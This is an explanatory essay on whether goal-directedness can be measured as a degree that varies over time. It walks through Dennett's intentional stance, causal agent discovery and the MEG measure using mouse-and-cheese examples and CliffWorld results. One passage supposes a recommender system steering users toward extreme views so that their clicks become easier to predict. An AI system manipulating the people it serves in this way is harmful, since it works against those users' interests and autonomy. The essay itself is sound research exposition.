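# Should goal-directedness be measured as a matter of degree that changes from moment to moment?

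## What a measure of goal-directedness has to measure

Goal-directedness is the extent to which a system's behaviour is organised around bringing about some outcome. Biologists apply the term to bacteria that swim towards food, psychologists to people who choose actions by their consequences, and AI researchers to software agents that work on a task. Goal-directedness matters in AI safety because many worries about advanced AI concern systems that pursue the wrong goal, or pursue a goal too hard. Philosophers have disagreed since the 1940s about what makes behaviour goal-directed. More recently, biologists and computer scientists have tried to quantify it.

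A small example shows why they can give different numbers. A mouse stands in a long corridor with cheese ten squares to its right. It takes six steps towards the cheese, then wanders for six more, three towards the cheese and three away. How goal-directed is this mouse?

Classifying a walk as goal-directed or not requires a cut-off, and nothing in the walk itself determines where to put it. In *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, Lee and McShea (2020) complain that philosophers of biology have mostly treated goal-directedness as present or absent, even though moths and sunflowers seem to respond to their goals in a graded way. They measure it by degree and decline to name a threshold.

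A degree still has to cover some span of time. Over the whole walk, nine of the mouse's twelve steps go towards the cheese. All six do in the first half, but only three of six do in the second, which is what coin tosses would give. Whether goal-directedness comes in degrees and what time span to measure it over are separate questions, though writers often conflate them. Someone could give each animal a single degree for life, or hold that goal-directedness is all-or-nothing at any instant and that the mouse lost it after step six. Lee and McShea write that the degree "varies continuously with time and circumstance", but they measure persistence (the tendency to get back on course) and plasticity (the ability to find the goal from different distances) by pooling many moves or many runs, and they assume that the animal's propensities stay the same throughout. Their data therefore support variation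 with circumstance much better than variation over time.

The answer also depends on the candidate goal. Suppose the mouse was heading for the sixth square, perhaps because the floor is warm there. Then it went straight to its goal and stayed within two squares of it, so the "wandering" counts as success. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) raises a subtler version of this problem. The mouse might want this piece of cheese or any piece, and it might want to eat it now or claim it and eat it later. Whenever an observer can describe a goal with a list of conditions, adding one more condition gives a different goal, and the same behaviour often fits both.

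Finally, whether behaviour looks goal-directed depends on what the observer knows or assumes. An observer who knows that a draught blows away the smell of cheese at the sixth square will call the last six steps a search, while a less informed observer will call them aimless. In a similar case from the forum post *Goal-directedness*, an agent seems to pick up objects at random from an identical-looking set, until the observer supposes that the agent is after a hidden property that only some of them have. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that every judgement about agency, including goals, rests on prior commitments about where the system ends, what counts as its own action, and which goals count as meaningful.

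### The mouse in formal terms

Researchers usually write such cases down as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, a rule that gives the next state, a reward, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the present state and action. In the corridor, the states are the squares, the actions are left and right, and the reward is 1 on the cheese square and 0 elsewhere. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-dimensional version, in which a language model moves up, down, left or right through a grid with walls.

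A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation, written π(a | s). If the mouse goes right nine times in ten when it stands on square 3, then π(right | square 3) = 0.9. An episode is one complete run of the task, here twelve steps, and a trajectory is the sequence of situations and actions in that run. A utility function scores outcomes. Researchers use it to write down a candidate goal, for example by assigning +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it does not.

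These definitions affect whether goal-directedness can change from moment to moment. Suppose the mouse's last six steps are left, right, left, left, right, right. It then leaves square 5 four times, once on its way out and three times while wandering. If the states are just squares, the policy must give the same probability of moving left each time, so it cannot represent a change in behavior partway through the episode. To represent one, the researcher must add something to the state, such as the number of steps taken so far. But then the mouse again has one fixed policy, which prescribes heading straight out early and wandering later. Whether its goal-directedness changed depends on whether the researcher scores that policy as a whole or scores each stretch of the episode separately.

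The score itself is often a log-likelihood. Take a hypothesis about the mouse, look up the probability it gave to each step the mouse actually took, and add up the natural logarithms of those probabilities. The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits, and a total closer to zero means better prediction. A hypothesis of pure coin-tossing gives every step ln 0.5 = −0.69, or −8.32 nats for the walk. The best hypothesis with one fixed probability is that the mouse steps towards the cheese three times in four, and it gives 9 ln 0.75 + 3 ln 0.25 = −6.75. Knowing about the cheese is therefore worth 1.57 nats over the episode. Fitting the two halves separately gives a different picture:

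| Steps | Towards the cheese | Gain over chance (nats) | Gain per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 | 9 of 12 | 1.57 | 0.13 |
| 1–6 | 6 of 6 | 4.16 | 0.69 |
| 7–12 | 3 of 6 | 0 | 0 |

A mouse that spread its three wrong steps evenly over the walk would get the same 1.57 for the episode, so the single number doesn't distinguish a steady, slightly careless mouse from one that gave up halfway. But the split into halves was chosen after looking at the data, and adding adjustable numbers to a description never makes it fit worse. Six steps is also weak evidence, since a fair coin has a 1 in 64 chance of landing heads six times in a row.

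*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) bases its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), on this kind of comparison with chance. In the paper's simplest example, the mouse chooses once between left and right. It scores 0.19 nats if it goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8, and 0.69 nats if it always does.

### The intentional stance

The idea that goals are connected to prediction comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and most formal measures of goal-directedness start from it. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) described several strategies for predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, an observer predicts from the thing's material make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, the observer ignores the physics and assumes that the thing will do what its designer meant it to do, which is how people know when an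 alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery.

An observer who takes the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent. The observer works out what it ought to believe, given its position and purpose, then what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act to further its goals given its beliefs. The mouse can smell cheese to the right, so it believes there is cheese there. It is hungry, so it wants cheese, and it will go right. The prediction need not be exact to be useful. Dennett points out that assuming a chess opponent wants to win rarely singles out one move, but it cuts dozens of legal moves down to perhaps half a dozen.

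Dennett claims that having beliefs and desires consists entirely in being reliably predictable in this way. He himself raises the objection that everything would then qualify, using the lectern in his lecture room as an example. One could describe the lectern as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting above all to remain there, and this correctly predicts that it will stay put. Dennett rules the lectern out because the description adds no predictive power, since everyone already knew what the lectern would do and chose the beliefs and desires to fit.

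To compute this, a researcher needs a model of how an agent with a given goal would act and a score for how well that model predicts the actual behaviour. The lectern example shows that the researcher also needs a baseline, a rival prediction that doesn't use goals. MacDermott and colleagues use random choice. Another option is to model the system as a device, which follows a direct rule from inputs to outputs. Because predictions can be better or worse, the result is automatically a matter of degree. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a forum summary of Dennett's essay for AI safety researchers, therefore recommends debating how much sense it makes to consider a system an agent rather than whether it is one.

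The intentional stance does not settle the other choices. It can be applied over a second or a year, so it does not determine the time span. Dennett also concedes that two rival interpretations of the same person may be about equally good, but he insists that how well an interpretation predicts is an objective fact, regardless of who adopts it. Rajcic and Søgaard also start from the possibility of multiple interpretations, but conclude that a measurement reveals only the relation between a system and the framework someone used to model it. Both positions allow several good descriptions of one mouse. They disagree about whether the success of a description, once someone has fixed it, is a fact about the mouse.

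### Intelligence, success and inner representation

Goal-directedness is easy to confuse with intelligence. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* defines intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which requires both ability and breadth. A bacterium moving up a food gradient has little of either, but Lee and McShea still count it among the clear cases of goal-directed behaviour. Conversely, a very capable system may not use its abilities. How far the two can differ in general is unsettled, and Abel and colleagues say that the relation between intelligence and agency is not yet well understood.

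Success at the task should not stand in for goal-directedness, even though it is easy to record. In the discussion accompanying the forum post with the hidden-property example, the post's author gives the example of a zebra swimming across a river as fast as it can. How goal-directed its swimming is should not depend on whether a crocodile gets it. *Toying With Goal-Directedness*, which Adam Shimi (2020) collected with three fellow researchers, includes a post whose title makes the same point, "you are allowed to be bad at accomplishing your goals".

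In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) separate goal-directedness from ability by comparing an agent's performance with what its own abilities would allow, with random performance set at zero. An agent that measures blocks badly will not build the tallest tower, but it can still be fully goal-directed if it does its best with poor measurements. Most of the language models they tested in early 2025 did not fully use an ability they had. They estimated a block's height reasonably well when that was the whole task, but much worse when it was one part of a larger task.

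The mouse's last six steps are therefore ambiguous, because it may have lost interest in the cheese or just lost the scent. Arghal and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of measures based only on behaviour. An agent may fail consistently because it lacks ability, not because it lacks a goal. The problem gets worse over shorter time spans, because a few bad steps give less evidence of the cause.

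Reaching the cheese also doesn't prove that the mouse was pursuing it. Psychologists contrast goal-directed action with habit, which is automatic and responds little to changes in the outcome's value. A mouse that has only learned to turn right will keep turning right after someone spoils the cheese. In an ordinary episode, this mouse and one pursuing the cheese may take the same path, and we can tell them apart only when the circumstances change.

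Another question is whether the measure should look inside the system. In his *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), Dennett counts any system whose behaviour the intentional strategy predicts as an intentional system, "whatever its innards". He thinks people wrongly imagine desires as sentences stored in the head because they can put their own desires into words. Rajcic and Søgaard cite brain recordings from mice that fit this view. The recorded cells tracked the animal's progress through a task, which Rajcic and Søgaard take to mean that the mice did not need to represent the goal explicitly to reach it. Arghal and colleagues also distinguish behaviour from inner representation, but they want to examine both. They use a model's internal activity to decode where it represents itself and the goal as being, then check whether its moves make sense given those locations. This helps them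 interpret wrong moves, since one that follows from a mistaken representation is a different kind of evidence from one made with a correct representation.

### What earlier writers expected of a definition

Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman went on to review earlier writing on the subject, from Dennett to the neuroscience of habit and the AI safety forums. They drew five tests from it for any proposed definition:

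- Goals cannot be just the set of all utility functions. They must form a narrower set, or be something else altogether.
- The definition should come with a way of explaining systems by their goals, and the advantage of that explanation over a purely mechanistic one should grow with goal-directedness.
- Generalisation, in the sense of adapting behaviour to changes in the environment, should increase with goal-directedness.
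- So should the timescale of the goals that the system considers.
- Being able to accomplish the goal in many contexts should matter only up to a minimum, while efficiency, meaning how fast the system accomplishes it, should increase with goal-directedness.

The reviewers offered these tests as a summary of other people's intuitions and did not vouch for each one. The corridor example shows why utility functions must be restricted. A function that assigns 1 to the exact twelve steps the mouse took, and 0 to every other walk, makes the mouse a perfect maximiser, and a similar function would make a falling stone one too. The timescale test has less support. It comes almost entirely from AI safety, where the feared scenarios involve long-term plans, and biologists would call a short-sighted animal goal-directed. It also concerns how far ahead the goal lies, not how long a stretch of behaviour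 one measures. A mouse might plan for next winter at noon and have dropped the plan by one o'clock. None of the five tests determines whether a definition should give that mouse one value or two.

Researchers have answered in four ways. Some treat goal-directedness as a property that a system either has or lacks. Others assign a degree of goal-directedness to a whole policy, so that one number covers both the march and the wandering. A third group treats it as a quantity that rises and falls within a single episode. A fourth group holds that there is nothing to measure apart from an observer's choices about the goal, the system and the model.

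## Goal-directedness as a property a system has or lacks

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would switch to another policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit fits this definition, because it will change the price once it learns that its customers have become more sensitive to cost. A rock blocking a pipe does not, because it will not grow if someone fits a wider pipe. The paper offers the definition as one way of spelling out Dennett's idea that agents act for reasons. It also proposes the definition as a test of goal-directed influence, since only a system that adapts in this way can be trying to affect an outcome.

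This is the best argument for treating goal-directedness as something a system has or lacks. Either the consequences of an action help to explain why the system takes it, or they don't. The rock's size, for example, does not depend at all on the width of the pipe.

### Mechanism variables

The paper's main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so with probability 0.75 it lands on the side it chose, and otherwise it lands on the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. A causal graph of this example has three ordinary variables: the mouse's choice, its position, and whether it gets the cheese. Arrows run from the choice to the position and from the position to the cheese, because each variable directly affects the next.

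Kenton and colleagues then add a mechanism variable for each ordinary variable, which specifies how that variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for the position is the slip rate, the mechanism for getting the cheese is where the cheese tends to be, and the mechanism for the choice is the mouse's policy. Causal modellers often assume that mechanisms are independent of one another. For example, the law relating altitude to temperature stays the same when people build their towns higher up. A mouse that wants cheese breaks this assumption, because its policy depends on the slip rate and on where the cheese tends to be. The graph therefore needs arrows from those two mechanisms to the policy. These point the opposite way from the ordinary arrows, linking later events back to the earlier choice.

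The test depends on when an experimenter intervenes. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes interventions made before an agent selects its policy from those made afterwards. If the experimenter moves the cheese once, after the mouse has settled on a policy, the mouse has no chance to adapt. To change the mechanism, the experimenter moves the cheese in every episode and waits until the mouse finishes learning.

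### Running the test

With the original settings, going right gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) and going left 30 per cent, so a competent mouse goes right. When the experimenter changes the settings so that the cheese is on the right only one time in ten, the two figures swap. The mouse passes the test because it starts going left.

Next the experimenter puts the cheese back and makes the floor so slippery that the mouse lands on the wrong side three times in four. Going left is again the better choice, with a 70 per cent chance of getting the cheese. Suppose this mouse never learns that the floor is slippery and keeps going right, so it fails to adapt to this intervention. Its graph has an arrow to the policy from the cheese's placement but not from the slip rate, whereas an ideal mouse's graph would have both.

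The algorithm turns such results into labels in three steps:

1. Hold all variables fixed except two, change one of the two, and see whether the other responds. If it responds to any change, draw an arrow. Repeat for every pair.
2. Find the "terminal" arrows between mechanisms, which mark what the agent values for its own sake. The arrow from the cheese's placement to the policy is terminal if the policy still responds when getting the cheese has no further effects, and stops responding when the mouse's choice has no effects.
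3. Label a variable a decision if a terminal arrow runs into its mechanism, and a utility if one runs out of its mechanism. Decisions and utilities that terminal arrows connect belong to the same agent.

Getting the cheese affects nothing else in this graph, so the mouse meets the first condition for a terminal arrow. To check the second, the experimenter holds the mouse on one square whatever it chooses. A mouse that switched sides to reach the cheese now has no reason to switch. If a mouse still turned towards the likelier side, the algorithm would not label its choice a decision, because the turning didn't depend on whether it moved the mouse. The ideal mouse's arrow from the slip rate isn't terminal, because the mouse stops responding to the ice once its position doesn't affect whether it gets the cheese. The algorithm therefore treats position as a means and cheese as the goal.

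Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithm recovers the correct graph under five assumptions. One is that every agent picks the best available policy after every intervention. The mouse that ignores the ice doesn't do this, so the proof doesn't cover it, though it would still get its label. Another assumption is that only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal arrows. Assuming this is close to assuming the definition, so the theorem cannot be evidence that anything that adapts this way has a goal.

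### What changed conditions reveal

Moving the cheese tests whether a mouse wants it or has only learned to turn right. MacDermott and colleagues' measure, MEG, covers behaviour only under given conditions, and they concede that such interventions may be needed to tell true goals from spurious ones. The test also works when there is only one choice between two options, which leaves very little past behaviour to analyse.

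Kenton and colleagues apply it to a proposal for recommender systems, the software that picks content for users. Such a system might push people towards extreme views because that makes their clicks easier to predict. Earlier researchers proposed rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, and concluded that it would then have no incentive to change those opinions. But engineers commonly fit such models to the clicks of past users. If people reacted differently to recommendations, the fitted model would be different, and the system would learn a different policy. The system therefore adapts to how its recommendations change people's minds, though nobody could tell this from a log of what it recommended.

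### Who decides what counts as a mechanism?

The algorithm requires someone to specify which variables are mechanisms. MacDermott and colleagues model a similar mouse with two graphs that they regard as essentially the same causal model. In the first, the cheese's position is an ordinary variable that the mouse observes before choosing, and the algorithm finds no agent. In the second, they add mechanism variables, and the algorithm finds an agent.

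Ryan Carey, a co-author of the work on causal games, raised a similar objection in a comment on the forum post where Zachary Kenton (2022) announced the paper. To apply the definition to a physical system, one must know what counts as its policy. Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts, and doubted that such questions have right answers. Tom Everitt, one of the paper's authors, agreed that the formalism relies on a division of variables but pointed to an appendix that derives one from repetition. Suppose a gambler picks a slot machine, sees the payout and picks again. The odds in the first round affect the payout, which affects the gambler's policy in the second. If the modeller drops the first round's choice and payout from the graph and merges the two rounds, an arrow from the odds to the policy remains.

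Repetition provides a natural division, but only after someone has decided what counts as a round. Roman Leventov objected, in a comment on the *Discovering Agents* post, that the method treats policies as fixed within a round, although a reflective agent can change its policy after a single event. Under this method, the length of a round is thus the shortest time over which a policy can change.

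A researcher can partly avoid this problem by giving each step its own decision variable, as Kenton and colleagues do in an example with two successive decisions. The mouse, for example, heads for the cheese for six steps and then wanders for six. If moving the cheese changed its first six choices across many episodes but never its last six, the algorithm would label only the first six as decisions. A yes-or-no property can therefore change from step to step. But the experimenter has to observe many episodes (strictly, infinitely many) to measure each policy. If a mouse gave up at a different step each time, it would show some adaptation at nearly every step, and the algorithm would not detect when it stopped trying in any one episode.

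The choice of ordinary variables also matters. Kenton and colleagues describe a graph with three variables: a thermometer's blueprint, the thermometer, and whether its reading is correct. The algorithm labels the blueprint a decision and correctness a utility. If the blueprint is left out of the graph, the algorithm labels the thermometer a decision, and if correctness is left out, it labels the thermometer a utility. Kenton had no results on coarser variables but expected that they would usually preserve whether any agent is present, though not how many there are. In the abstract of the journal version, Kenton and colleagues (2024) claim only to discover agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

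### Adaptation that happened earlier

A thermostat always responds to the room's temperature by the same rule. Kenton and colleagues imagine replacing its heater with a device that cools. The thermostat would still switch the device on whenever the room is cold, making the room colder, so it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built a different thermostat had they known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

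They treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning, which shapes behaviour through rewards, in the same way. The training process is an agent, but the policy it produces generally isn't, because it stops changing after training. Everitt made a similar argument about the spinal reflex, which inherits its agency from evolution because it would be different if humans had evolved in a different world. He contrasted these cases with "proper agents", such as humans, who can adapt to a new environment without evolving again.

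Kenton and colleagues consider it an insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. This is plausible as an account of where goal-directedness comes from, but it is little help in assessing a single episode. If a system did all its adapting during training, the result applies to the training process and the trained system together, and it cannot show whether the system's goal-directedness differs between its third step and its ninth.

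Language models complicate this further, because one whose weights are fixed may still stop using a command when a user tells it that the command now deletes files. The model has adapted its policy if the modeller treats the message as information that a mechanism has changed, but it has followed the same policy throughout if the modeller treats the message as an ordinary observation.

### Weak adaptation and the case for grading it

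The algorithm draws an arrow if the policy changes at all. Here are four mice after the experimenter has moved the cheese so that it is on the left nine times in ten, with the ice unchanged. Regret is the best possible chance of getting the cheese, 0.70, minus the mouse's own chance.

| Mouse | Chance of going right, before and after | Chance of cheese after | Regret | Arrow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
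| Switches completely | 1.00, then 0.00 | 0.700 | 0 | Yes |
| Switches partly | 0.90, then 0.40 | 0.540 | 0.160 | Yes |
| Barely changes | 0.90, then 0.89 | 0.344 | 0.356 | Yes |
| Never changes | 0.90, then 0.90 | 0.340 | 0.360 | No |

The last two mice do almost equally badly, yet only one gets an arrow. The theory excludes such cases by assuming that agents always choose the best policy, but real animals and AI systems don't always do so. In practice, whether a mouse gets an arrow would also depend on the amount of data. By common statistical standards (a 5 per cent false-alarm rate and an 80 per cent chance of detection), an experimenter would need roughly 15,000 episodes in each condition to detect the change in the mouse that barely changes, but only a handful for the one that switches completely.

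A later refinement does not solve this problem. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) point out that any variable can count as a perfect agent if the utility function attributed to it scores every outcome the same. They therefore define a "non-trivial" agent as one whose policy also differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. This excludes the rock, but any difference in policy, however small, is enough to meet the condition.

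Jørgensen and colleagues report degrees when they apply their framework to groups. They simulated five countries whose 1,000 citizens voted on pollution levels, changed the citizens' preferences, and tried to predict the results by treating each country as a single agent. Compared with predicting no change, the single-agent approach cut the error by 95.0 per cent under a voting system that charges people for the costs their votes impose on others, and by 88.6 per cent when the median vote won. When a randomly chosen citizen decided, the error rose by 9.3 per cent.

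The obvious reply to the problem of weak adaptation is to measure adaptation by degree. In the later forum post *agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, three of whom had co-written *Discovering Agents*, propose measuring how fast a system adapts, how well it performs afterwards (for example by regret), and how wide a range of changes it can handle, both in its environment and in its goal. They rank a human above a fish and a fish above a thermostat, so the thermostat, which failed the original test, now has a low place on the scale. How well a system adapts may also indicate what it has learned. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that any agent that keeps its regret below a bound across a large enough set of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment, and that the model is exact if the agent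 is optimal.

A defender who gives this reply gives up most of the yes-or-no view. They can still draw a real distinction between no adaptation and some, but it puts the mouse that barely changes in the same class as a human. The researcher would have to choose a more useful dividing line, such as a maximum regret, and also decide which changes to try, how much each should count, and how long to wait. The wait affects the result because a mouse that switches sides only in the next episode counts as adaptable if the researcher measures over two episodes, but as rigid if they measure within one.

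The idea of testing behaviour under changed conditions still applies when goal-directedness is measured by degree. MacDermott and colleagues, who call their own approach "gradualist" and the earlier one "essentialist", suggest that researchers could compute MEG on behaviour under interventions, but leave this to future work.

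## Goal-directedness as a degree: how well a goal predicts the actions

MacDermott and colleagues also build on Dennett's idea, but they say a system pursues a goal to the extent that the goal predicts its actions. Unlike *Discovering Agents*, their definition does not require the system to adapt when the world changes. Their measure, MEG, needs no mechanism variables, so it gives the same score to the two graphs of the mouse that Kenton and colleagues' algorithm treats differently.

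### Adding a goal to a causal graph

In the main example, a mouse starts in the middle of a small grid, with cheese equally likely to be on its left or its right. The mouse observes where the cheese is and then moves towards or away from it. The causal graph has three variables: the cheese's position, the mouse's move, and whether the mouse gets the cheese.

To find out whether the mouse wants the cheese, the researcher turns this graph into a causal influence diagram, which divides the variables into decisions, utilities and everything else. *Agent Incentives* (2021) calls the arrows into a decision "information links", because they show what the agent knows when it chooses. The mouse's move becomes a decision with one information link, from the cheese's position. The researcher then attaches a new utility variable to the outcome, worth +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.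 This utility is a hypothesis about the mouse that the researcher then tests, unlike in Kenton and colleagues' algorithm.

### The least committal prediction

A goal alone does not predict behaviour, because a mouse may be better or worse at reaching it. If the model mouse never made mistakes, a single wrong step by the real mouse would have probability zero under the model, and the log-likelihood would be minus infinity. MacDermott and colleagues therefore build a model mouse for every average utility a policy can attain, which in this example is every value from −1 to 1.

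Many policies can reach the same average. A mouse averages 0.6 if it goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time wherever the cheese is. It also averages 0.6 if it always goes to the cheese when it is on the left and does so 60 per cent of the time when it is on the right. The second policy treats left and right differently, which wanting cheese doesn't explain. MacDermott and colleagues choose the policy with the highest entropy, meaning the most random one that reaches the required average, which here is the first policy.

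The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed this way of choosing between probability distributions in 1957. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, extended it to agents that act, see what happens and act again. Their causal entropy adds up the randomness of each action given only what the agent could have known at that point. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that maximising the randomness of whole trajectories instead would also reward randomness in the agent's surroundings. The model agent would then lean towards actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes. For example, a model mouse looking for cheese would favour icy floors over dry ones just because its movements on ice are less predictable.

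Ziebart and colleagues proved that their distribution has the smallest worst-case prediction loss, measured by log-likelihood, among predictors that know only the constraints. They also showed in a simulation why a model should allow for mistakes. They tried to learn a helicopter pilot's aims from five deliberately imperfect flights of 100 steps each. A rival method did poorly because it looked for a cost function under which the flights were optimal, and no such function existed.

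That work belongs to inverse reinforcement learning, where the aim is to infer which reward function an expert is following. MacDermott and colleagues adapted it to measure how far a system follows a goal at all.

### The definition and a worked example

Let π be the real policy and m a model policy from the family just described. At decision t the agent is in situation sₜ, picks dₜ, and has nₜ options. Then:

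MEG(π) = max over m of E[ Σₜ ( ln m(dₜ | sₜ) − ln (1/nₜ) ) ]

The first logarithm measures how well the model predicted the action, and the second measures how well a uniformly random guess would have done. The sum runs over all decisions in the episode. E averages over episodes produced by the real policy, and the maximum is taken over models, which selects the one that predicts best.

In a single choice, each model policy gives an action a probability proportional to exp(β × the action's expected utility), where β is the rationality parameter. When β is zero, all actions are equally likely. As β grows, the best action becomes increasingly likely. When β is negative, the worst action is the most likely.

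If a mouse goes to the cheese with probability 0.8, the best-fitting β is ln 2, or about 0.69. Getting the cheese then has weight exp(ln 2) = 2 and missing it has weight exp(−ln 2) = 0.5, so the model mouse gets the cheese with probability 2/2.5 = 0.8. The model's predictions score 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50 nats on average. Giving each outcome probability 0.5 scores ln 0.5 = −0.69, so MEG is the difference, 0.19. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, the best β is infinite, the predictions score 0, and MEG is 0.69.

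| Probability of going to the cheese | Best β | MEG (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −∞ | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | −0.69 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 1.10 | 0.37 |
| 1 | ∞ | 0.69 |

Nearly half of the maximum score is gained between 90 and 100 per cent success, while a mouse that succeeds 60 per cent of the time scores barely higher than one that moves at random. The scores are also symmetrical, so a mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the same maximum score as one that always takes it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that MEG measures how unlikely a policy's performance is to be accidental, and that perfect avoidance is not accidental. They add that anyone who disagrees can make the score negative whenever the policy does worse than random. The later measure by Everitt and colleagues works this way, because it sets random performance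 at zero.

### What the score guarantees

MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying a utility function by any number except zero, or adding a constant to it, leaves MEG unchanged. A measure needs this property because the units of utility are arbitrary. Plugging a utility function into the older method, with β fixed at 1, would not provide it. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, the predictions would score −0.13 with utilities of +1 and −1 but −0.018 with +2 and −2. The mouse would seem more strongly directed at the cheese only because the utilities were on a larger scale. MEG avoids this problem because β halves when the utilities double.

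MEG provably lies between zero and the sum of ln nₜ over all decisions. A uniformly random policy scores zero. A policy reaches the maximum if it is the only best or only worst policy. If several policies are equally good, the model divides probability among them and predicts each one less well. If the utility function gives every outcome the same value, every policy scores zero.

MEG's upper bound grows with the number of decisions, so scores from tasks of different lengths are hard to compare. A mouse that goes to the cheese with probability 0.8 in each of four separate trials scores 0.77, more than a mouse that never errs but has only one trial. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they interpret MEG as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one, and longer tasks offer more evidence. But this means a long task can produce a high score from a weak tendency.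 Dividing each score by its maximum would correct for this here, giving 0.28 for the first mouse and 1 for the second.

A system also scores zero for any utility function whose value it cannot affect. If nothing the mouse does changes whether it gets cheese, all policies attain the same average utility. The most random of them is the uniform policy, so the model predicts the mouse's actions no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard dispute this treatment using two examples, a grid with no cheese and a grid where a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes.

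The last theorem compares how goal-directed an agent is towards a means and towards the end it serves. In the example, the mouse stands in a row of squares with cheese at the far left or far right. It smells which way the cheese lies and moves, then does both again. Its moves affect its final utility only through the final state of the grid. MacDermott and colleagues prove that in such cases the agent is at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate thing (here, the final state) as towards the later one (the utility). They call the intermediate thing a pseudo-terminal goal, because an observer can't tell it from something the agent wants for its own sake.

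The proof sets the utility of each intermediate state to the average utility of the later outcomes it leads to. Every policy then has the same expected utility whether it is scored on the intermediate state or the later outcome, so every model policy available for the later goal is also available for the nearer one. Other utility functions over the intermediate state are allowed too, so the best fit for the nearer goal is at least as good. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that an agent with goals for next week must also appear to have goals for tomorrow, so researchers don't have to wait for the distant outcome. This holds only if the researcher records everything about tomorrow through which today's decisions affect next week. The theorem is about when outcomes happen, and it gives no lower bound on the score for a shorter run of decisions.

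### When the goal is unknown

Often nobody knows which utility function to test. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of someone who suspects that a content recommender influences users' preferences but doesn't know in what direction. They extend MEG to a class of utility functions by computing the score for each function and taking the highest.

One natural class is all utility functions over some chosen target variables. If the target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, the mouse can like cheese, dislike it or not care, so there are only three functions to consider, ignoring scale. The first two always give the same score, because one is the other multiplied by −1. For systems that take instructions, MacDermott and colleagues recommend including the instruction among the targets. An assistant that fetches whatever the user names may look aimless to someone who records only what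 it fetched.

### Computing it

In a Markov decision process with many steps, an action's value depends on what the agent will do later, and the model agent will make mistakes then too. Ziebart's soft value iteration accounts for those later mistakes by working backwards from the last decision. The soft value of an action is its expected immediate utility plus the expectation of (1/β) ln Σ exp(β × soft value), where the sum runs over the actions available at the next step. Ordinary value iteration replaces this second term with the expected value of the best next action, and the two methods agree as β goes to infinity. The model agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × the action's soft value).

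MacDermott and colleagues prove that this gives the unique most random policy for each attainable average utility, so only β remains to be found. Their algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Compute the soft values and the model policy for the current β.
2. Compare the average utility of the real policy with that of the model policy.
3. Raise β if the real policy does better, and lower it if the model does better.

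For the mouse that succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the real average is 0.6. At β = 0 the model's average is 0, so the search raises β. At β = 1 the model's average is 0.76, so the search lowers β, and it settles at β = 0.69, where the two averages match. The search cannot get stuck at another value, because predictive accuracy has a single peak as β varies.

When the utility function is unknown, the researcher can represent candidate functions with a neural network and adjust its weights along with β. This search can miss the best fit, so it gives only a lower bound on the true score.

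A researcher who lacks the policy itself can average over recorded trajectories. MacDermott and colleagues call this estimate unbiased, but it is unbiased only if β is fixed in advance. When the researcher fits β to the same recordings, the estimate tends to be too high. After a single trial, even a mouse that chooses by tossing a coin gets 0.69, because a β of either plus or minus infinity predicts its one move perfectly. With many trials, the excess summed over all trials shrinks to about half a nat.

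### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested both algorithms in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and must reach the top right, but the top row between them is a cliff. At each step, wind has a 0.3 probability of pushing the agent one extra square up. The goal square is worth +10, cliff squares −10 and all others −1.

The first experiment used policies that pick a random action a fixed share of the time, from 10 to 90 per cent, and otherwise act optimally. The researchers scored each policy against the true reward and against the best utility function they could find with a small neural network.

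| Random actions | MEG, true reward | MEG, unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.008 | 0.091 |

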